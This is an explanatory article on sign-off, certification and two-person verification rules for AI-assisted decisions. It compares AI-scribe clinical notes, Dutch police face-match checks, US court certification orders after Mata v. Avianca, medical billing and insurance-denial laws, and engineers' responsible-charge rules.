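# Attestation, certification and two-person verification rules for AI-assisted decisions

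## Sign-off rules, second-checker rules and what they are meant to do

Attestation, certification and two-person verification rules are requirements, in law, professional codes and workplace policy, that a human vouch for a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Some require one named person, the *signer*, to attest to, certify, seal or sign the work and take responsibility for it. Others require *two-person verification*, in which two people must each confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Most of these rules are older than artificial intelligence. Engineers seal drawings, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and nurses check dangerous drugs in pairs. Software now drafts doctors' notes and lawyers' briefs and selects the faces that police analysts compare, so signers often vouch for work they did not produce. It is an open question whether having to sign makes people check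 such work better or only determines who is blamed for errors.

The terms differ by profession. An *attestation* is a signed statement that the signer did something, such as reviewing a record or being present at a procedure. A *certification* is a formal statement to a court or an authority that a document meets a standard, with penalties if it does not. Lawyers certify their court filings, and some of those filings have contained a *fabricated citation*, a reference to a court decision or quotation that does not exist, often generated by a language model. Engineers must meet a stricter standard, *responsible charge*, which is the degree of personal control a licensed engineer must have over work before sealing it.

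### A signed note and a face match

*Ambient Documentation*, from UTHealth Houston, a university health centre in Texas, describes how clinicians use software to draft notes from patient visits. The clinician gets the patient's consent, and the program records the conversation and sorts it into a draft note with a history, an assessment and a plan. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

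Two speakers at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026 showed how this can go wrong. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist in San Francisco, described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctor and patient clearly decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe software wrote "Continue tacrolimus." John Lee, an emergency physician, described a less obvious failure in *AI in Clinical Practice*. In his hypothetical example, a scribe leaves out a symptom and a physician signs the note five seconds later, between patients. The omission is then part of the legal record, other systems copy from that record, and the next AI summary treats the error as confirmed history.

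The Dutch police require more than one expert to examine a possible face match. Their facial recognition system, CATCH, held photographs of 868,900 suspects and convicted people at the end of 2023. An expert loads an image of an unknown person, corrects software errors such as misplaced eyes, and gets back a list of the most similar faces, with reference numbers but no names. According to *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, a possible match then goes to two other experts. Each compares noses, lips and ears and writes down a conclusion without seeing the other's findings or knowing who the other is.

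Politie's *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (2024), the national police's account of the method, describes how disagreements between the two experts are resolved. If their conclusions are close, the more cautious one stands, so "many indications" of the same person from one expert and "indications" from the other are reported as "indications". If one expert finds indications of a match and the other finds many against it, the result is inconclusive. When the two are further apart, a manager looks for a procedural mistake and, on finding one, gives the comparison to two new experts. Even an agreed match counts only as a lead for investigators, not as direct evidence. Because one expert's doubts can downgrade a match and one expert's confidence isn't enough to establish it, the pair should report fewer false matches than a single expert would, but also miss some true ones.

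The Dutch pair practises *blind verification*, a second check by someone who does not know the first checker's conclusion. The check is not completely blind, because every pair of faces they receive has already looked like a match to someone, and experienced analysts presumably know that. British practice is closer to a *visible second review*, in which the second person can see the first conclusion; nursing studies call this a primed check. In the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, one trained operator decides whether there is a match and passes it to an investigating officer for further checks. The EU's AI Act has its own two-person rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording.

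### Three meanings of a signature

A person who signs might mean "I checked", "this is correct" or "I answer for it". The first is a claim about what the signer did, and the second is a claim about the document. The third is a commitment to take responsibility, and it binds the signer whether or not the first two claims are true.

A doctor who signs an accurate AI-drafted note without opening it is responsible for that note. A colleague who reads every line of another note but misses a symptom the software left out is responsible for that one too. A rule that requires only that the signer accept responsibility can therefore assign responsibility as intended even if nobody reads the notes.

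Most rules combine the three meanings in a single signature. Under UTHealth Houston's guidance, the clinician signs after a review, and the signature "represents provider attestation that the documentation is accurate and complete" and marks the moment when the clinician assumes responsibility for the contents. In the guidance's example of misuse, a provider signs a batch of AI-drafted notes without reading them, and several describe physical examinations that never took place. The guidance classes this as a risk to the integrity of the record, with consequences for coding, billing and audit. These are reasonable concerns for a compliance department, and they show that the attestation of accuracy is the meaning with a department responsible for it.

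Some rules distinguish between the possible meanings of a signature. The US rule on electronic signatures in food and drug records, eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, requires each signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". *ClawXiv* (2026), a proposal for archiving research that people write with AI, applies the same distinction to drafts. If an AI wrote the substance and a human made small corrections, a signature that claims authorship is false, and the accurate meaning is approval. *ClawXiv* proposes storing the AI's draft unaltered and having the human sign each set of changes as a separate layer. This would record what the signer changed, but it would not distinguish a careful reader who found nothing to fix from someone who never looked, since both leave an empty layer.

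A signature can also come before the work exists. CHCANYS (2026), an association of New York community health centres, offers its members a template that clinicians sign once. The form tells them to review AI drafts, and edit them where necessary, before the drafts enter the record. By signing, they also commit to prevailing professional standards in using the technology. The signature is therefore closer to a promise to check than a statement that they have checked.

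In practice, a signature tends to mean "I answer for it" because a court can establish who signed long after the event, but has much less evidence of what the signer did in the minute before signing. Clinicians also seem to understand signing as taking on liability. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock AI tool that recommended drugs and doses, and found that uncertainty about legal liability would lead them to avoid its output. Respondents to a survey about AI that prescribes autonomously, reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), feared that they would be liable by default for the AI's mistakes. One would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its errors, and another thought that providers who took on the liability should be paid for it. These are small samples and volunteered remarks, so they are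 evidence of how some clinicians read the rules but not of how many do.

### What the rules are supposed to achieve

The most obvious purpose is to prompt a check. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a mandatory sign-off as a gate that lets no output take effect until a person acts. If a system instead gives a supervisor a few seconds to veto and otherwise goes ahead, a distracted supervisor lets everything through. A sign-off rule stops the work until somebody acts, but that act may be only a click. Baum and Laux say that a person who approves every item without judgment satisfies the form and provides no oversight. They also see a difficulty when the same person runs a process and oversees it, as the doctor does with the note, because familiarity helps with the work but erodes the critical distance that a check needs. One of their remedies is to place an independent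 overseer at another level of the organisation, which is also part of the reasoning behind second checkers.

Sign-off rules also give an injured person someone to hold liable. Without a signer, a patient harmed by a wrong note faces a software vendor, a hospital and a clinician who can each blame the others. The threat of liability is also meant to deter carelessness, but it can do so only if the signer has time to check, could find the error by checking, and thinks someone might discover a failure to check. A signer can be sued even when these conditions are not met.

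A sign-off also leaves a record of a name and a time, which gives an auditor or investigator a place to start. Some sign-offs serve purposes that nobody wrote into the rule. A respondent in *The Clinician's Veto* objected to automating prescription refills because signing the requests was how the clinician kept track of which patients were due for a visit. Being interrupted by each request was useful to the clinician almost regardless of whether the request was right.

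The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists the claimed benefits of a second checker in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch, 2025). Under the "four-eyes principle", a second person is meant to catch occasional mistakes, reduce the influence of one person's biases and strengthen accountability. The Supervisor recommends that the two people review in sequence when there is time for reflection, and judge simultaneously and independently when the first opinion might sway the second.

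Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles for the human, including correcting errors, carrying accountability, adding friction, and a "warm body" role. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) adds acceptance, meaning that certain work counts as valid only if a human owns the decision and bears the consequences, as when an accountant certifies financial statements or an engineer stamps structural plans, even if AI did the analysis. A rule may serve some of these purposes and fail at others, so whether it works can be judged only against a specific purpose.

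### Automation bias and its two errors

*Automation bias* can undermine rules meant to prompt a check. It is the well-known tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking other information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes the resulting errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

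Signing "Continue tacrolimus" after deciding to stop the drug would be an error of commission. Signing the note with the missing symptom is an error of omission, which is probably harder to prevent by asking for a review. A doctor who reads the tacrolimus line can see that it contradicts their decision. Nothing in the other note looks wrong, so reading it more carefully does not help much. The doctor can find the missing symptom only by comparing the note with the conversation, from memory or from a recording.

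Face searches are open to the same two errors. An expert may accept a wrong candidate because the software ranked the face highly, or may conclude that the police have no photograph of a suspect whom the software ranked too low to show. The Dutch procedure guards against both, but more strongly against the first. Two more experts review each possible match, while only one more expert repeats a search in which the first found nobody. That expert works without the earlier results but uses the same software, so both experts can miss a face that the algorithm consistently ranks too low.

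People also trust computers too much when no AI is involved. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people believed the computer's figures even though theft on that scale was unlikely. They also discuss a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, in which the opposite bias, against automation, caused harm. A rule that frightens people into distrusting every output would cause more harm of this second kind.

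### Better checking, or a different person paying

A hospital that introduces a sign-off rule can judge whether it improved checking by tracking the *miss rate*, the share of real errors that a checker fails to catch. Measuring it requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers often plant *seeded errors*. Security screening does this routinely. Software inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. TechDispatch recommends the technique for people who oversee automated decisions.

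Lowering the miss rate takes time and can lead checkers to reject more correct outputs. In an invented example, a clinic signs 1,000 AI-drafted notes a month, 40 of which contain a serious error, and its doctors miss half of those errors. A new rule adds one minute of checking per note and cuts the miss rate from a half to a quarter. Doctors now catch ten more errors a month, at 100 extra minutes per error. Then the clinic buys a better scribe that makes a serious error in only four notes a month. With the same drop in the miss rate, the rule now catches only one more error a month, for 1,000 extra minutes. Doctors may also wrongly change sentences that were correct. So a rule can improve checking and still not be worth the extra time and mistaken corrections, and whether it is worth them can change with the next version of the software.

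Weaker measures are easier to get and can mislead. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The Supervisor cites this figure in TechDispatch as a reason to doubt the officers' independence. It is one, but officers reviewing a tool that is right 95% of the time would ideally agree with it at exactly that rate. In *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*, the Dutch police report 1,693 images from Dutch investigations, 1,033 of them good enough to search with, and 424 recognitions. They do not report how many possible matches the two later experts rejected, which would begin to show what the extra experts contribute.

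Testing these rules requires the right comparison as well as the right measure. A signature rule should do better than the same person checking the same work without having to sign, and a second checker should ideally do better than one checker with as much time as the two together. Changes in how much the tool is used can also distort the result. If physicians respond to liability by dropping the tool, as some of those Mansi and colleagues interviewed expected to do, errors from the tool will fall even if each output is checked no better than before.

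If a rule only shifts blame, the same errors get through at the same rate and a different person is liable for them. Such a rule can still be useful, because compensation matters to the person harmed and a signer who keeps paying it may eventually demand better software. But the rule may be unjust if the signer had no realistic way of finding the error, and it can give everyone else the impression that somebody is checking.

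Several kinds of evidence bear on which pattern holds. Formal theory can show what a signer or second checker has reason to do under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect is in a real office. Experiments with seeded errors come closest to a direct answer because researchers know where the errors are and can vary one rule at a time, though participants rarely risk losing a licence or being sued. Observers in hospitals can see whether staff carry out the check and how they shorten it on a busy shift, but they usually cannot tell how many errors were missed. Court records document real penalties and fabricated citations, but only those that somebody noticed, and a rising count may reflect more lawyers using AI as easily as worse checking. Cases and studies of blame show who is held responsible but provide almost no evidence on whether anyone became more careful.

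Much of the best evidence here comes from people checking the work of other people or of simple machines. A nurse who recalculates a colleague's drug dose has a short task with a definite answer, while a doctor reading a page of fluent AI prose has neither and is looking for errors that may be rarer and better hidden. Results on how second checkers behave towards each other may carry over fairly well to AI-assisted decisions, but miss rates probably will not.

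## The rules for a single signer: court filings and medical records

A lawyer's signature has a more exact legal meaning than a doctor's. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in US federal courts, requires lawyers to sign every pleading, motion and other paper, and people without a lawyer to sign their own. According to Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, the signer certifies that the filing has no improper purpose, such as delay or driving up the other side's costs, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it, and that its denials fit the evidence.

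The certification covers only the signer's knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so it is mostly a claim to have checked. A lawyer who researches a point properly and still gets it wrong has not broken Rule 11. Filing a correct brief without looking anything up arguably does break it, though the lawyer will probably face no consequences. The judge decides afterwards how much inquiry was reasonable, and can sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party, but only as much as is needed to deter a repeat. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper.

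### *Mata v. Avianca* and the judges' orders

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. In 2023 his lawyers opposed Avianca's motion to dismiss with a document that cited six court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, but he was not admitted to that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. When Avianca's lawyers said they could not find the cases, LoDuca and Schwartz stood by the citations and later filed what they presented as the text of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under the existing Rule 11, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

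Judges began issuing new rules anyway, even before the fine. The New York Times reported on the case on 27 May 2023, and three days later Judge Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on the subject. (A standing order is a judge's own set of requirements for every case in that courtroom.) Everyone appearing before Starr had to file a certificate at the start of the case, stating either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Like the template that New York's community health centres offer their clinicians, the certificate was a promise about documents that had not yet been written.

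Other judges soon worded their orders differently. A week after Starr, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania told lawyers to disclose any use of AI in a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation. Baylson's order covered all AI, not only generative AI, so it plausibly applied to search engines and grammar checkers, which did not invent cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois asked lawyers to name the tool and explain how they had used it, but did not ask for a new certificate. Instead, Fuentes would presume that a Rule 11 signature meant that the filers, as "living, breathing, thinking human beings", had read the authorities they cited. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, Fuentes later withdrew the order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

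Two Canadian courts asked only for disclosure. In June 2023 the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba directed filers to indicate in court materials how they had used AI, and the Supreme Court of Yukon required them to name the tool and its purpose. Disclosure shows a judge which filings to be suspicious of, but it doesn't commit anyone to checking them. Some later orders forbid AI use. Yeary, a litigator who surveyed American orders for the Drug and Device Law blog in April 2026, found that two Ohio judges ban AI drafting in cases before them. The federal court for western North Carolina requires filers to certify that they used no AI in their research beyond what standard legal databases contain.

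Later certificates are meant to establish who did the checking and how. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) requires every filing before Judge Nina Wang in Colorado to state whether the drafters used generative AI, and everyone who helped draft it must sign that statement. If they did use it, each must certify that a human reviewed the AI's language for accuracy and that the citations refer to real authorities. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party may file it again. In *Mata*, Schwartz, the one who knew about ChatGPT, would have had to sign alongside LoDuca and vouch for the result. But the order lets "the filer or another human" do the review, so two drafters could each assume that the other had done it.

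Judge John Cronan in New York asks filers what they did to check their filings. The form, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), has a box for "I personally reviewed the filing for accuracy" and another for filers who did not, with a note that failing to do so breaks the court's rules. Filers who did review the filing must describe how they verified each legal authority and factual assertion. This is a better design than a bare certificate, such as the checked box alone, because someone can show that a description is false. For example, if a lawyer writes that they looked up every case in a named database, the database's search history might contradict them.

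The orders also differ on whether the signer can delegate the check. The North Carolina certificate accepts a check by an attorney or a paralegal. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification by "a person responsible for the document". Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports a stricter view in its title. A paralegal can check whether a case exists as well as a lawyer can. The stricter view makes more sense for checking whether the case supports the argument, because that is a legal judgment.

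### The rules of 2026

By 2026 whole court systems were writing rules to replace or prevent this variety. New York came first, adding Part 161 to its state court rules through the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Florida followed with the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. It published the rule on 20 November 2026, and its *FRAP and Local Rules* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The fullest account of the rule's terms is РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news report that draws on Reuters and the court's own documents.

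| | New York, Part 161 model rule | Florida, Rule 2.515(d)(2) | Tenth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 June 2026, where a court adopts it | 15 June 2026, in all state courts | 1 January 2027 |
| Covers | Papers prepared with an AI tool | Every filing | Filings prepared with AI |
| What the signer certifies | A careful review took place, and the paper contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes or other material | The legal authorities identified "exist and are accurately cited" | A human verified that the authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments |
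| Sanctions | "Sanction or other remedial action" | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, attorneys' fees or others, after notice and a chance to be heard | Loss of the affected argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or affirming the decision below, money penalties, the opponent's costs and fees, professional discipline |

All three apply to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. New York does not impose its certification statewide. Part 161 sets a policy that courts should neither ban AI in court papers nor require filers to disclose it, while the certification is in a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore. National Law Review describes Manhattan judges who already had their own rules. Most of these rules required a certificate, and some required the lawyer to identify which passages AI had written.

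Florida's wording has the signer state that the document is correct, but not how they know or whether AI was involved, so there is no need to decide whether a grammar checker counts as AI. New York's model rule has the signer make claims about both the document and the review. It defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human-defined objectives, which probably includes a modern legal search engine. This broad definition does little harm because the rule only requires users of such tools to do a review that the court already expected of them.

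The Tenth Circuit's certificate covers citing a real case for something it did not decide, an error that New York's certificate doesn't clearly cover. A lawyer can check that a case exists in about a minute, but must read it to find out whether it supports the argument, and a busy lawyer has most reason to skip that reading.

The rule's penalties can also fall on someone who had no part in the checking. According to РАПСИ, the court may sanction the lawyer who signed, the client, or both, and if it discards an argument, the client loses that argument even without having seen the brief. The client may be able to sue the lawyer afterwards, but that is a slow remedy. The court could dismiss appeals before the rule, too. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected an appeal by a woman without a lawyer and gave her misuse of generative AI as an alternative ground for dismissal.

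### The argument that Rule 11 already suffices

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, nearly adopted a certification rule first. Its proposed Rule 32.3, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, would have had filers check one of two boxes, certifying either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, citations and legal analysis for accuracy and approved it. Lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reported. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that they must already check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

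Grossman and colleagues had argued against special certificates the year before. A lawyer who files invented cases has made no reasonable inquiry, so Rule 11 applies, as do the professional rules on competence and candour towards the court, under which a lawyer can lose their licence. If those penalties don't deter someone, one judge's order seems unlikely to. They also thought the orders did damage, because lawyers had to track inconsistent and sometimes vague requirements, disclosure could expose a lawyer's strategy, and people who could not afford a lawyer might be scared away from a useful tool. Grossman and colleagues preferred public notices, or court-wide rules adopted after public comment.

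The Texas Lawbook also raised the concern that certificates would lead to satellite litigation, meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. Yeary expects and welcomes these disputes, and advises lawyers to read their opponents' certifications for grounds to challenge the filings.

The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings. According to the explanation given to Reuters and relayed in InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that nobody had checked. That is evidence that Rule 11 alone was not stopping the problem, but not that a second promise to do the same thing will. New York's advisory committee had a more modest purpose, writing in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative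 Judge* (2025) that filers would have no trouble understanding their duty to review, but that a rule would make them aware that generative AI invents material. Such a reminder seems most useful to people representing themselves, since by late 2026 few practising lawyers probably need it.

A specific certificate makes violations easier to prove. Under Rule 11, a judge has to decide whether the signer's inquiry was reasonable, whereas under Florida's wording, an invented case is enough to show that the signer's statement was false. Some judges come close to this standard using Rule 11 alone. In Oklahoma, Robertson (2026) tells filers in *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* that a reasonable inquiry requires a human to verify the authorities, that any citation to a nonexistent one may be a violation, and that disclosing AI use earns no leniency.

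The Florida court's main aim, according to its commentary as quoted by Workplace Privacy Report, was to replace its lower courts' varied disclosure and certification orders with one statewide rule. New York's committee feared that without a model rule, judges would keep writing their own. Both states ended up asking for less than some of their judges had. The new rules therefore don't show that either state believes certification improves checking.

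### What a clinician's signature attests

American medicine has no counterpart to Rule 11. Federal regulations for hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, require every entry in a medical record to be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. Authentication identifies that person but does not certify that they read the entry in any particular way, so hospitals decide for themselves what a signature means, as UTHealth Houston does.

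Doctors make a stricter promise when they bill. On Medicare's standard paper claim form, the doctor certifies that the information is true, accurate and complete and that the services were medically necessary. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government, and it defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard of the truth. The provider in UTHealth Houston's example of misuse is therefore in serious legal trouble if the invented examinations appear on a bill. A note that wrongly includes "Continue tacrolimus" may not change the bill, so that error is left to malpractice law and licensing boards, which usually act after the patient has been harmed.

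Teaching hospitals faced a version of the AI-scribe problem decades ago. A resident, a doctor still in training, sees the patient and writes the note, and a senior physician signs it and bills for the visit. Medicare generally pays the senior physician only if they were present for the key part of the service, and its claims manual gives examples of what the record should contain. The physician can state that they saw and evaluated the patient, reviewed the resident's note and agree with it, noting any exceptions. Writing only "Agree with above" or just countersigning the note is unacceptable because neither shows whether the physician was present.

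This is a sensible model for notes drafted by software, because it requires an act that gives the signer something to compare the draft with. But the attestation itself is only text, which electronic record systems can insert with a keystroke. Medicare allows such macros if the physician adds them personally, but it does not accept a record in which both the resident and the physician used only macros. It has also relaxed the paperwork since 2019 by letting a resident or nurse document that the senior physician was present, so the person attesting to the physician's presence may no longer be the physician.

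### Laws on AI-drafted records and insurance denials

Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on the patient's record, if they review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients that they are using AI. Civil penalties start at $5,000 for a negligent violation. Because the review duty is a condition of diagnostic use, it is unclear whether it covers an AI scribe that only turns a conversation into a note.

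Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that sends patients clinical information written by generative AI must include a disclaimer unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. New York's court committee similarly concluded that a lawyer who had properly reviewed a paper did not need to disclose the use of AI. But the patient or judge cannot tell whether someone read the text or only clicked through it, and the exemption gives clinics a reason to label messages as reviewed when someone only clicked through them.

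The most detailed requirements cover insurance denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law therefore requires more than human sign-off on an AI's decision.

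It does not say how long the review must take. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials, which a simple matching program had queued. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor working at that speed would have a hard time claiming to have considered a patient's history, but a regulator would need timing data to show it, and a signature does not record how long the doctor spent. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, addresses batch denials more directly. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial for medical necessity individually, use independent judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

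What a signer must do before signing varies. A Florida lawyer need not have taken any particular step as long as the citations turn out to be right, while a lawyer in the Tenth Circuit must be able to say that a human verified them. A teaching physician must have been with the patient, a Texas clinician must have reviewed the record, and a California insurance reviewer must have considered three specified things. Checking is easier for lawyers in one respect, because they can look up whether a cited case exists, and their opponents have a strong incentive to do the same. A clinician's note can't be checked against a database in this way, and there is usually no opponent reading it.

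## Engineers' seals and auditors' signatures on AI-assisted work

No one can check a drainage plan, or a clinician's note, by looking it up in a database. State boards that license engineers in the US regulate the work long before anyone signs it. A lawyer may sign a brief that a colleague wrote if the inquiry behind it was reasonable, but an engineer may generally seal a design only after controlling its development.

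### What a seal certifies

A seal is a licensed engineer's personal stamp, placed next to a signature and date on plans, specifications, calculations and reports. Under the Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Seals* (2015), it means either that the engineer prepared the document or was in responsible charge of it, or that the engineer reviewed another licensed professional's document in enough depth to take responsibility for it.

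Alabama recognises responsible charge only when the engineer has met and documented four conditions. The client must have asked the engineer, or the engineer's firm, for the work. The engineer must have supervised its preparation and contributed to it before it was finished, reviewed the final version, and had the authority to change it and used that authority wherever needed.

California defines responsible charge in a statute and a more detailed rule. The *Professional Engineers Act* (California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists, 2025) requires "independent control and direction" of the investigation or design, through the engineer's own initiative, skill and judgment. Under the Act, the term does not refer to financial liability. Responsible charge is therefore closer to "I directed this" than to "I checked this", and other law determines who pays. When a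 California engineer uses the word "certify", it expresses only a professional opinion, not a guarantee, whereas a Florida lawyer certifies that the cited authorities exist.

Rule 404.1, in the same board's *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023), requires the engineer to make, or review and approve, any decision that could endanger life, health, property or public welfare before anyone carries it out. These decisions include which alternatives to investigate, which design standards and materials to use, and how to test the result. To judge whether an engineer was in responsible charge, the board considers whether the engineer can answer questions from fully competent engineers in the same branch, such as why they chose a method of analysis or what the alternatives would have cost.

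Alabama looks mainly at what the engineer did during the project, and California at what the engineer knows about it. A seal doesn't show either one. In a case Oklahoma decided in 2026, a firm's plans carried the seal of an engineer who had left in 2023 and had neither prepared nor approved them. A permit office could not have known this from the seal. The licensing board found that the firm had in effect told clients and permitting authorities that the engineer had prepared, reviewed and approved the plans under lawful responsible charge.

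### How AI strains responsible charge

Most of this wording is older than generative AI. California last amended its rule in 2005, according to the history note in the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* (2024). North Carolina let engineers exercise responsible charge only over employees until May 2024, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed*.

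Suppose an engineer gives an AI tool a site survey and a list of requirements and gets back a full set of plans ten minutes later. In Alabama, an engineer can rely on an in-depth review alone only for documents by another licensed professional, so a review isn't enough for the AI's plans. To seal them, the engineer must have supervised their preparation and contributed before they were finished. Almost every engineer would meet the contribution requirement if typing in the requirements counts. If it doesn't, an engineer may not seal the plans even after spending three weeks checking them.

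Alabama's rule for engineers who take over a colleague's unfinished project suggests a middle course. The successor must redo the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes, but may keep the drafting. An engineer who treated an AI tool like a departed colleague could keep its drawings but would have to redo its engineering. That would be safe, but it would lose much of the time the tool saved.

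California's rule adapts more easily to AI-assisted work, because reviewing and approving a decision counts as much as making it. But the decisions are hard to find in AI-generated drawings, which contain thousands of choices with nothing to mark the ones that could hurt somebody. A junior engineer can say which pipe sizes they considered and why they rejected the others. The reviewing engineer can ask an AI tool for its reasons too, but the answer may be a plausible account produced afterwards. Having to answer a peer's questions is still a useful test, because an engineer who worked through the design to prepare for them would have checked it properly. However, boards mostly investigate after a complaint, and few engineers ever face the test.

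Some engineers and architects stretched the meaning of responsible charge long before AI. In *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals* (O'Beirne, 2024), an engineer recalls the head of an architecture firm who reported sealing five to ten projects a week. That leaves four to eight hours per project in a 40-hour week with no other work. O'Beirne doubts that anyone could be in responsible charge at that pace, and warns that time sheets could become evidence before a licensing board. AI drafting tools will probably make this pace more common, since they speed up drawing much more than review.

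States already disagree about whether a professional may seal work after reviewing it only at the end. O'Beirne contrasts Virginia, where the professional must critically examine other people's work both during and after its preparation, with Maryland, where an appeals court held in 1997 that an architect who reviews and approves a document may stamp it. An architect who stamped an AI-generated plan after carefully checking only the finished version would comply with the Maryland ruling but might well break the Virginia rule.

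### The case of Engineer A

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on scenarios with unnamed parties. Its Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns Engineer A, an environmental engineer who is technically strong but unsure about writing. The mentor who reviewed Engineer A's drafts has just retired. A client needs a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data. The client also needs plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A uses an unfamiliar AI program for both the report and the design documents.

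Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, then seals it and sends it to the client as a draft. Engineer A gives the design only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. The client also finds misaligned dimensions in the design and notices that it lacks safety features required by local regulations.

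The ethics board reached a separate finding on each act:

- **Drafting the report with AI** was partly ethical. Thanks to the thorough review, the report stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, and using AI to write was not in itself deceptive. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out technical citations, and both were breaches.
- **Drafting the design with AI** was not unethical in itself. Sealing it without having maintained responsible charge was.
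- **Not telling the client about the AI** broke no duty, unless the contract required disclosure. The ethics board still encouraged engineers to consider disclosing AI that plays a significant role.

The finding on disclosure is hard to reconcile with the reasoning before it. According to the discussion, AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, so the duty to give credit for engineering work warranted disclosure. But the conclusion compares AI to other design software, which engineers need not disclose. A version for members, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), keeps both passages.

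NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires an engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion, so reviewing a design after it is prepared, without having been involved in it, is not enough. Read strictly, the definition may also rule out the AI-written parts of the report, because Engineer A supplied the material and a few prompts and then reviewed the output. The ethics board accepted the report because the review was thorough, and compared that review to checking an intern's draft. In practice, then, the board judged both the report and the design mainly by how thoroughly Engineer A had reviewed them.

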